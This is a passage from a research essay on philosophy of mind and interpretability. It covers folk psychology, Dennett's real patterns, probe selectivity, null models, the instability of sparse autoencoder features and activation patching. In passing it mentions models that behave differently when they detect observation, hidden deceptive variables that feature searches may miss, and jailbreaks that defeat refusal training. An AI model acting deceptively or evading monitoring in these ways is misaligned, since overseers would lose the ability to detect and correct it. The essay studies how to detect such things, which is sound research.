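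Daniel Dennett attacked the first premise. In *Two Contrasts* (1991) he argued that folk psychology is a craft, a set of skills for predicting and explaining people, and includes no theory of how the brain stores things. On this view, it can be true that Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel even if that belief is not a separate state in his head. It could mean that he would have stopped suspecting the butler if he had learned that the hotel was open, but not if he had learned that the train was running. A system can pass that test however it stores its information. I suspect most people do mean more than this by "he used this belief and not that one", but it is hard to show that they must.

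Andy Clark's reply concerned the second premise. He argued that weights and units are only one level at which to describe a network, and pointed to NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text. Its hidden activations formed sensible groups, with vowels separate from consonants, and versions that started from different random weights ended up with similar groups. Two networks can therefore have something in common that comparing their weights would miss. Ramsey and his co-authors had anticipated an appeal to activations, and answered that activations are too brief to be beliefs, which last overnight. In Chalmers's terms, Clark's groups are evidence that occurrent states are discrete, but they don't show whether stored beliefs are.

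"Every unit takes part" also doesn't imply "nothing is discrete". In a network with two units, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) both involve both units, but they are at right angles. Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the activations therefore raises the value along the first direction by 1 and leaves the value along the second unchanged. So information can be spread over all the units and still have parts that can be changed separately. The same is possible for weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues altered the weights of a single layer so that a language model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. One such edit doesn't show that a model stores all its facts separately, but it does show that the second premise needs testing on each network, because a network that has to encode 16 propositions in four hidden units is a poor guide to others.

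The move from the third step to the fourth is also doubtful. People who thought whales were fish were badly wrong about them, but whales still existed. Ramsey and his co-authors thought that beliefs would turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid that chemists once believed to be heat, because the mistake would concern something so central. Stich later gave up this inference, on the grounds that there is no agreed account of how wrong a theory can be before its terms refer to nothing.

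If a network's information isn't stored in separate parts, nobody can delete one of its beliefs without affecting the others, whether or not "belief" is the right word.

### Beliefs as patterns in conduct

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Dennett start from behaviour, holding that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of what it does. Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together, because to want something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Davidson's "radical interpreter" of 1973 has to work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis, replying in 1974, let the interpreter use every physical fact about the stranger. Chalmers sees his own project as a descendant of Lewis's. Interpretability researchers are in roughly the position Lewis imagined, because they have all the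 physical facts but no agreed way to derive beliefs from them.

Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a full list, whether or not anybody has noticed it. This is his answer to the worry that beliefs which aren't separate parts of a system exist only in the interpreter's mind. His example is a picture of 900 dots in alternating black and white bands, with some dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bands takes very few, but the description must also say which dots are exceptions. By the standard formula from information theory, the exceptions take about 422 bits if 10 percent of the dots are flipped and about 730 if 25 percent are. At 50 percent they take all 900, and there is no pattern left. On this account, attributing beliefs to a system gives predictions that are sometimes wrong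 but better than none, and how much they help is a fact about the system. Dennett accepts the awkward consequence that two interpreters may find different patterns in the same noisy behaviour, with different exceptions, and neither need be mistaken.

Dennett's most famous case is a chess program. A programmer complained that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because it told opponents they could expect to chase the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant "get the queen out early". The tendency came from everything else the program did. This kind of representation is called tacit, meaning that the system acts as if it had the belief or goal, though no part of it carries that content.

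A catalogue of features, however long, may not describe everything a network does. A chess program with an internal picture of the board still has to choose a move. If it looks up a stored rule for how knights move, something has to apply that rule, and if that took another stored rule, the chain would never end. At some point the program must work in a way that respects a rule without storing it. Similarly, when a program prefers one move to another after searching two hundred moves ahead, some variable presumably records the choice, but the reasons for it may be represented only in the search as a whole. Bacteria, too, behave in many ways that help them multiply without representing that as an aim.

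If a model's goals were tacit in this way, someone could check every feature in it and miss a dangerous goal. Looking for features would still be worthwhile, because finding a dangerous goal would be informative.

Fodor's reply to the chess program concedes a good deal. On his theory, a system must explicitly represent what it is thinking about, such as the position on the board, but it need not represent the rules by which it thinks, which can be built in. By that standard, the maze network would have to represent where the cheese is, but its tendency to go there could be built in. Fodor would presumably not have called that tendency a desire, but an interpretationist would if treating it as one helped predict enough of what the network does. Goal realists and goal reductionists in AI safety have a similar disagreement.

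### How far behaviour can take one

The table of stored replies from the first section is a problem for interpretationists. Ned Block used a machine of this kind in 1981 to argue that behaviour can't be enough for intelligence. If the replies are good enough, a pure interpretationist has to say that the table has beliefs, although it only looks up replies.

A more practical difficulty is that small changes in a prompt can greatly change how real language models behave. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two possible explanations. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess has no interest in poetry. Or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied outputs. Both could be true, but both make it easier to explain away any result, so each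 needs to make predictions of its own.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers should start from behaviour, observed across many contexts. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that the client is innocent, and plan accordingly, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to the next, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. Because both guide action and both have to be fairly consistent, a probe that predicts whether a model treats a statement as true does not show whether the model believes the statement or only accepts it. To find out, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see what changes.

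They recommend varying the training, the system instructions, the prompts, the tools a model can use and how much of the earlier conversation it has. They cite a precedent from neuroscience, where researchers had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals applied to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, the researchers realised that prey produces signals that reach only a small part of the body. When they applied signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the whole-body signals had not revealed.

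This is a good argument for better experiments, but it doesn't favour behaviour over internals as much as Friedman and Duede suggest. Researchers can read the same probe while they vary the stakes. If the reading changes with the stakes but not with the evidence, that points to acceptance. In the fish, too, behaviour mattered because it led to a mechanism. Williams and colleagues similarly call the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading.

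Behavioural evidence also has limits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody can test a model on every input, so an explanation based only on behaviour must either leave out large parts of the input space or lump different cases together. Such an explanation is likely to fail on inputs unlike those it came from. Friedman and Duede themselves acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

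### Does it matter whether they exist?

Friedman and Duede think researchers can answer most pressing questions about language models while largely setting aside whether the models have mental states. This comes close to pragmatism, on which explanations are tools and one should ask what they are good for. Williams and colleagues defend a moderate version. They object to the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. When researchers make a sparse autoencoder's dictionary larger, for example, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, and there is no principled way to say which dictionary is right. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no answer to find. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts of an animal, and the best division of a network may similarly depend on whether one wants to control its outputs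 or detect deception. (This doesn't make the parts fictions. Organs and cells are equally real.)

Realists reply that predictive success needs an explanation. Hilary Putnam argued that the accurate new predictions of science would be a miracle unless its theories were at least roughly true and the things they describe, such as electrons, existed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this "no-miracles" argument first to networks, arguing that a network that predicts new data very well must have an internal structure that corresponds to something in the world. They then apply it to explanations of networks. If a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and its variables meet Harding's conditions, they argue that it probably describes what the network is doing. They conclude that we should be realists about features, understood as variables in the network's computation.

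How strongly passing a test supports an explanation depends on how many false explanations were also tested. Suppose researchers test 1,000 explanations, of which 10 are true. All the true ones pass, and so do 5 percent of the false ones, which is about 50. Only one in six of the explanations that pass is then true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention that an early formal version of the no-miracles argument did not account for the number of false explanations, and they cite a later version that does. The problem arises for autoencoders that produce millions of features for someone to label. Thomson's tests are another reason for caution, because a single common factor predicted their correlations perfectly although no such factor existed.

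The first use of the argument gives a reason to think that a successful network has picked up some structure in the world, but it doesn't show whether that structure is explicit or tacit. The chess program had picked up a great deal about chess, yet "get the queen out early" was not explicitly represented anywhere in it. The second use is better in this respect because it requires an explanation to match what happens at each layer and to still hold when researchers intervene on the network.

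A network could also contain a real variable that people have no useful way to describe. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language models may use variables for which people have no concept. Researchers might know where such a variable is, when it is active and what happens when they change it, and still be unable to say what it stands for. One hypothetical case is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Expectation followed by revision" roughly describes what these have in common, but the network might be tracking something more exact. The paper also argues mathematically that there are more possible ways to sort a network's states than there are finite descriptions. This proves little by itself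 because, as the paper acknowledges, nearly all of those ways are arbitrary and no network uses them. Whether trained models contain variables that people have no concept for has to be tested empirically.

Their point about method is stronger. Probes find only what someone has thought to look for, so researchers who look for refusal, sentiment and truth will learn little about what else is there. Some variables may lack names for ordinary reasons, like a counter that tracks how often a step has run and corresponds to nothing in the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish concepts that people could learn with effort from ones they could never grasp, and admit that interpretability would be in serious trouble if many important concepts were of the second kind. For a realist, a variable without a name is as real as any other. A pragmatist can still find it useful to monitor or edit, but can't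 use it to explain much.

### When a useful fiction fails

Whether a variable exists makes a difference when conditions change, though pragmatists are right that it may make none in familiar conditions. For example, two chess programs might both tend to bring the queen out early. Program A gives a move 0.1 points for every extra square it opens up to the program's pieces. Program B does the same for all pieces except the queen, and gives a flat 0.5 points for bringing out the queen in the first ten moves.

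Suppose that in a typical opening, a queen move opens eight squares and a knight move opens three. Program A scores the moves 0.8 and 0.3, and Program B scores them 0.5 and 0.3, so both move the queen. The description "It wants to get its queen out early" predicts both programs' moves equally well. If the position is blocked so that the queen move opens only one square, Program A scores that move 0.1, against 0.3 for the knight move, and moves the knight. Program B still scores the queen move 0.5 and moves the queen. The description fails for Program A because no part of that program encodes the goal.

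The two programs also respond differently to editing. Deleting the 0.5 from Program B removes the habit without changing how it plays its knights and bishops. The only number to delete in Program A is the 0.1, and without it the program no longer takes the mobility of any piece into account. Someone who thinks Program A has a queen goal could not remove it without changing the rest of the program's play.

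A pragmatist can correctly answer that "it wants mobility" was always the more useful description of Program A, because it works in both positions. But nobody could have known this from typical openings. To find the description that stays useful, a pragmatist has to change the conditions and edit the parts, as a realist would. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "exists". The maze network presents the same problem. While the cheese was always near the top right corner, "it goes to the cheese" and "it goes to the corner" described the network about equally well, and only moving the cheese showed how they differ.

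Dennett's patterns can be real even if no separable part of the network corresponds to them. Such a pattern can persist under a wide range of changes, and within that range it is as useful for predicting behaviour as a separate part would be.

A variable can be real despite a failure under new conditions. Program B's bonus stops after ten moves, so an observer who tested it on move 15 might wrongly conclude that there had never been one. Yetman's traveller has a good map but holds it the wrong way round. In such cases, researchers have to check whether the variable still had its usual value when the behaviour changed, which requires a way of reading it.

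## When does reading a variable out of the activations show that it is there?

Suppose a probe predicts from a maze network's activations whether the exit lies to the left, and is right for 95 percent of new mazes. This accuracy alone doesn't show that the network has computed where the exit is. The probe may have computed the answer itself, or the answer may have been obvious from the picture of the maze and the layers so far may only have passed it along. Even if the network did compute the answer, later layers may not use it.

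Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a probe's score alone shows only that a variable is decodable from a layer. If a probe predicts from some layer whether a language model will refuse a request, it doesn't follow that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal.

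### When the calculation happens in the probe

Take two activations, *a* and *b*, that are each 0 or 1, and suppose the property of interest is whether they differ. No linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right. A probe with one hidden layer can get all four, by computing

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(b-a)$$

which is 1 when the activations differ and 0 when they match. It would score 100 percent even if nothing in the network ever compared *a* with *b*. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Such a probe could find the exit from the pixels of the maze, and a picture of a maze hasn't worked anything out.

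Arghal and colleagues found that a two-layer probe read the layout of a grid from a model's activations much better than a linear probe did. A gap like this doesn't show whether the model stores its map in a form that a linear probe can't read or the two-layer probe pieced the map together from simpler information.

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to check how well the same probe learns labels that mean nothing. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the task of giving each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. If "cat" happened to draw "past-tense verb", the right answer for "cat" was always "past-tense verb". A probe can learn such labels only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

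$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally good at the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly any labelling, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3 percent accuracy. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind did better with random labels (93.0 percent) than with real ones (92.3 percent).

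The table also shows that limiting a probe's capacity can raise selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 nearly quadrupled selectivity and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Penalising large weights also worked. So did training on fewer sentences, although having less training data lowered accuracy on the grammar task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. It is meant to stop a probe from doing worse on new data than on its training data, and a probe that has memorised a tag for every word already does well on new sentences made of the same words.

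Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid having to choose a probe size. They measure how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that relies on memorising needs a long message, however accurate it is.

A restricted probe can miss a variable that the network does contain. For example, if the network stored a variable as the difference between *a* and *b*, and later layers decoded it, a linear probe would miss it.

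Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks are a poor match for real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. They prefer to compare the activations with a degraded version of those activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model. That accuracy therefore depends on how easily a probe can tell words apart in the activations, as well as on the probe's power.

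ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and most words' part of speech is easy to guess from the word itself. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy doesn't show that it represents grammar better. The second layer's higher selectivity isn't clear evidence of better grammar representation either, since it could come entirely from word identity being harder to read there. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probes, and they interpret low selectivity cautiously, as a sign that one can't tell what information the probe used.

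A control task does not reveal whether a probe reads the wrong property. If the exit is always near a bright patch in the training mazes, the probe may learn to locate the patch instead. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on data where the two properties no longer occur together. In 2021 Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did this for grammar, using nonsense sentences with normal structure, and found that probes trained on ordinary sentences did worse on them. To test a probe for truth, one could train it on statements about cities and test it on arithmetic. A drop in accuracy does not prove that the probe read the wrong property, though, because the new inputs may contain less information about the variable, as they did in Garg's experiment.

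### The salmon in the scanner

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotional content. The scanner divides a brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately. With so many tests, some will give false alarms by chance. A simple correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 1,000 tests would require p < 0.00005 instead of p < 0.05.

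*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same weakness and some worse ones. Its opening demonstration uses BERT, a transformer language model, with random weights, so the network had not learned anything. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and whether the review was positive. Many correlations were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

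The correlations would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests, and the researchers deliberately did not apply one. The probe, however, succeeds because a random network still turns each word into its own fixed pattern of activations, so "wonderful" and "dreadful" stay distinguishable after many random layers. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which patterns go with praise. The information about sentiment comes from the sentences and the labels, and the network only preserves it.

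### Four ways for an explanation to fail

To separate these problems, the paper treats an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the network, such as "what would the output be if this activation were 0?" A researcher chooses the questions *q*, the kinds of explanation *e* to consider, and a measure *D* of how far a wrong answer is from the right one. The quality of an explanation is its average error:

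$$L(e) = \text{average over } q \text{ of } D(\text{network's answer}, \text{ answer from } e)$$

A linear probe fits this scheme, with linear functions as the permitted explanations and wrong predictions as the errors. The paper then distinguishes four failures:

| Failure | What goes wrong | What it implies about the variable |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the seed, the data or the settings, or is a chance finding | Often real but measured badly; a chance finding may reflect nothing |
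| Misspecification | Even the best permitted explanation has a large average error | It may exist in another form, or not at all |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | There may be no single variable of the kind claimed |
| Mismatch | The quantity measured is not the one the claim is about | The claimed variable may be absent, however good the measurement |

More data and repeated runs reduce estimation error but not misspecification. To fix misspecification, the researcher has to allow other kinds of explanation, as with the linear probe and the difference between *a* and *b*. The random BERT network shows estimation error in its uncorrected correlations. Its probe also shows a mismatch if anyone takes the probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment. A mismatch can also occur in a trained network. Ravichander and colleagues, cited in the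 paper, showed that probes can recover properties that a network carries from its input but does not use.

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest failure and gives a small example. An input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. If a researcher deletes either unit, the output is still always right, so the other unit seems to be enough. The deletions therefore don't show which unit carries the input to the output. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two units are interchangeable.

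Changing one unit at a time shows which explanation is right. If the input is 0 and someone sets *A* to 1, the output becomes 1, but an explanation that includes only *B* predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 instead rules out the explanation that includes only *A*, which leaves the one that includes both. The network carries the input's value in both units, so non-identifiability does not mean that the variable is missing. The mistake was to assume that a single unit had to be responsible. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

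The paper leans toward pragmatism, but it points out that realists need identifiability even more, because discovering the network's true algorithm requires evidence that rules out the alternatives.

### Comparing a network with random versions of itself

The paper's practical proposal is to run the whole analysis again on null models. For a probe, the researcher randomises the network's weights *B* times, trains a new probe on each version, and counts how many do at least as well as the probe on the real network. The p-value is

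$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 100 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If three match it, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even with only 20 random networks, p can be below 0.05.

The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of trained BERT did far better than guessing on 1,000 review sentences. On no layer did they do significantly better than probes on random networks, although the later layers were moving in that direction.
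- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.
- **Places.** A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The initial word vectors alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. Random layers on top of them reduced this to about 38 percent by the end, while the trained layers improved it slightly. By the last layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

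The places result shows why the choice of null model matters. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word vectors, so the comparison measures what the layers add. Training had put most of the information about where places are into the word vectors, so someone who asks whether the network has learned any geography should randomise those too. Other null models the researchers suggest include randomising only some layers, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels and using a half-trained copy of the network.

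Failing such a test doesn't show that a variable is absent. If a network receives a property in its input, preserves it and relies on it, a probe may still score no better on that network than on a random one. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, where the layers that failed still contained the information. Passing doesn't show that the network uses the variable either, but it does rule out that the probe, the input and the network's architecture are enough to explain the score. Without a null model, many probing results cannot rule that out.

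### Are the features of a sparse autoencoder the network's own?

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid some of these problems, because researchers don't choose in advance which variables to look for. If one produces a feature that responds only to legal language, a natural conclusion is that the network itself has a variable for legal language.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on versions with random weights. They took 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activated it. They scored each description by whether a language model could use it to tell where the feature was active in other text.

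In the larger models, features from trained and random networks got similar scores. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. So an untrained network can yield features that people can describe, as long as each word has a consistent vector.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose an input is a sum of a few sparse features, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the features' strengths and the columns of *D* are their directions. If a layer multiplies *x* by random weights *W*, the result is *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions have changed, but the same few features are still present at the same strengths, ready for an autoencoder to find. (Real layers also have nonlinear steps. In small experiments, these sometimes seemed to make the structure sparser still.)

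The descriptions were accurate, since a feature in a random network may respond only to the word "lion". The mistake is to treat a good description as evidence that the network learned to compute a variable. Heap and colleagues found a measure that separated trained networks from random ones. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few distinct words at every depth, whereas in trained networks they responded to a wider range of words in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores don't show what trained networks have learned, not that autoencoders miss it. They also mention earlier work on chess games, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

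The other way to build a null model is to randomise part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine of at least 0.8. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

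This version nearly matched normal autoencoders on description scores (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). It did about as well as they did on editing facts, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan without changing the language spoken there (0.73 against 0.72).

These directions were less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so training could still change the directions substantially. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score dropped to about 0.6, and the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder could reproduce fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in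 one comparison. Those two tests therefore distinguish learned directions from random ones, but predicting a concept from a single feature does not, since frozen directions matched trained ones at 0.70 in one setting. The problem is the same as with the salmon, because among 73,728 features a few will track almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from features they already knew. Each activation vector had 100 entries and was a sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The fourth, called TopK because it keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero, recovered 43 percent. Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of how researchers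 evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

### Different runs, different features

If a network had one list of variables and autoencoders found it, retraining an autoencoder should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30 percent of features were shared for autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent for autoencoders with about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one run, and many of those had good descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set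 of features is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses.

Small dictionaries can be much more consistent across runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an autoencoder with 15 features, for which five runs matched at an average rate of 93.3 percent.

Features also change with the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, discuss a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that splits into three in a larger autoencoder: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. They also trained a further autoencoder on the larger one's feature directions, and it broke those directions down into combinations of parts that resembled the features of smaller autoencoders, so neither dictionary was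 clearly more basic.

For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and estimated how often each of 16,384 features reappeared across training runs. About 52 percent were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Removing unstable features made little difference to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words.

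Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Suppose one autoencoder has three features at right angles to one another, and a second has a feature that points equally along all three. That feature's cosine with each of the three is 1/√3, or 0.58, so it counts as unmatched, even though the three can reproduce it exactly. The two autoencoders represent the same three-dimensional space with different axes. In such a case the space may be real while the individual features are arbitrary. This is non-identifiability rather than estimation error, so more training probably wouldn't fix it, and after 10 billion tokens about 8 percent of the features were still unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

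Stability also helped distinguish a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights, where the share of stable features collapsed even though many features could still get high description scores. Researchers can therefore use stability to screen features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features that reappeared most often across runs and, after brief retraining, got an autoencoder that reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead tries to make each run more stable by penalising large weights.

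But a stable feature can still be wrong, because an autoencoder can make the same mistake each time it is trained. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, an older type of autoencoder that penalises large entries was far more stable than TopK, with less than 1 percent of its features unstable, but it reconstructed the activations less well. Another type, JumpReLU, was also more stable than TopK, but it was one of the three types that recovered less than a tenth of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

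### The case for real features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest defence of features as real units. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of a few "atomic" features from a long list, and prove that this list is the only efficient one if the inputs are varied enough. No exact description can use fewer features per input, and any that uses a shorter list needs at least twice as many features for some inputs.

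They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which they must call a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Separate words for the tree and the sidewalk work better as soon as one appears without the other.

The proof doesn't show that atomic features exist, but a second theorem gives a way to test whether they do. It implies that an autoencoder too small to find every atomic feature should still find the most common ones, and a larger one should find those and more. Peng and colleagues checked three consequences on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search. Their autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features.

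Common features should persist as the dictionary grows, and about 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different texts should also share features, and between 26 and 59 percent matched, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the main directions of variation.

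One prediction was that broad features lost through splitting would come back. In the dictionary of 512 features, one feature responded to 96 percent of inputs beginning with "ab", as part of a general feature for the letter "a". In the dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding feature responded to only 24 percent of them, because a separate "ab" feature had taken over. The general feature recovered in much larger dictionaries. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller autoencoders use as many features per input as the largest ones, which suggests that splitting comes mainly from limiting that number too tightly.

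This is good evidence against the view that autoencoder features are arbitrary, and it weakens the argument from splitting in particular. It gives less support to the claim that the features are the network's own variables. The uniqueness theorem requires inputs that cover every combination of features, and real text does not cover them all. The experiments used embedding models rather than models that generate text. The three tests also compare autoencoders only with one another and with known properties of the text, so a feature could pass all three because it is present in the text, even if the model does not use it.

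In both sides' results, autoencoders find common features more reliably than rare ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Gerasimov and colleagues' stable features were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones, and Peng and colleagues' theorem guarantees recovery of only the most common atoms. A variable active only on the rare occasions when a model deceives someone would be among the hardest to find this way, so its absence from an autoencoder's dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

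## What does changing the activations show?

Changing a network's activations and watching the output gives stronger evidence that the network uses a variable than a probe's score does. It can still mislead, because an edit may have the expected effect where the network doesn't store the variable, or no effect where it does.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activations with zeros, with their average over many inputs, or with their values from a randomly chosen input (resampling). The choice matters a lot, partly because no value is obviously neutral. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling give completely conflicting results for the same neurons. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) mentions a pair of units whose activations always lie on a circle. Their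 average is the centre of the circle, a state the pair never takes.

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces some of a model's activations on one input with its activations on another input that the researcher picks. Suppose a researcher wants to know which components help a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on that sentence and stores one component's activations, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activations in place of the component's own. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably helps to recall where landmarks are.

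Steering changes a network's activations from *h* to *h* + *αv*, where *v* is a vector and *α* sets how much of it is added. Often *v* is the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another.

A researcher can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the component alone. If *v* has length 1, and *h*<sub>A</sub> and *h*<sub>B</sub> are the activations on the two inputs, patching from A into B gives

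$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

The value along *v* now comes from A, and everything at right angles to *v* still comes from B. Researchers often find a suitable direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains *v* until the patch produces the output they want.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes answers them when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its training.

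| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
| Intervention | Does setting the activations to a chosen value change how often it refuses? | Editing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested | Whether this is *the* mechanism of refusal, and whether the edit works on new jailbreaks |
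| Counterfactual | For one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have produced a refusal on that run | Whether it would do so for any other prompt |

An edit's overall effect on a set of prompts doesn't establish its effect on each prompt. Suppose an edit raises the number of refusals from 20 in 100 prompts to 60. It may have turned 40 answers into refusals, or it may have turned 50 answers into refusals and 10 refusals into answers. In the second case, "the edit makes the model refuse" is false for those 10 prompts.

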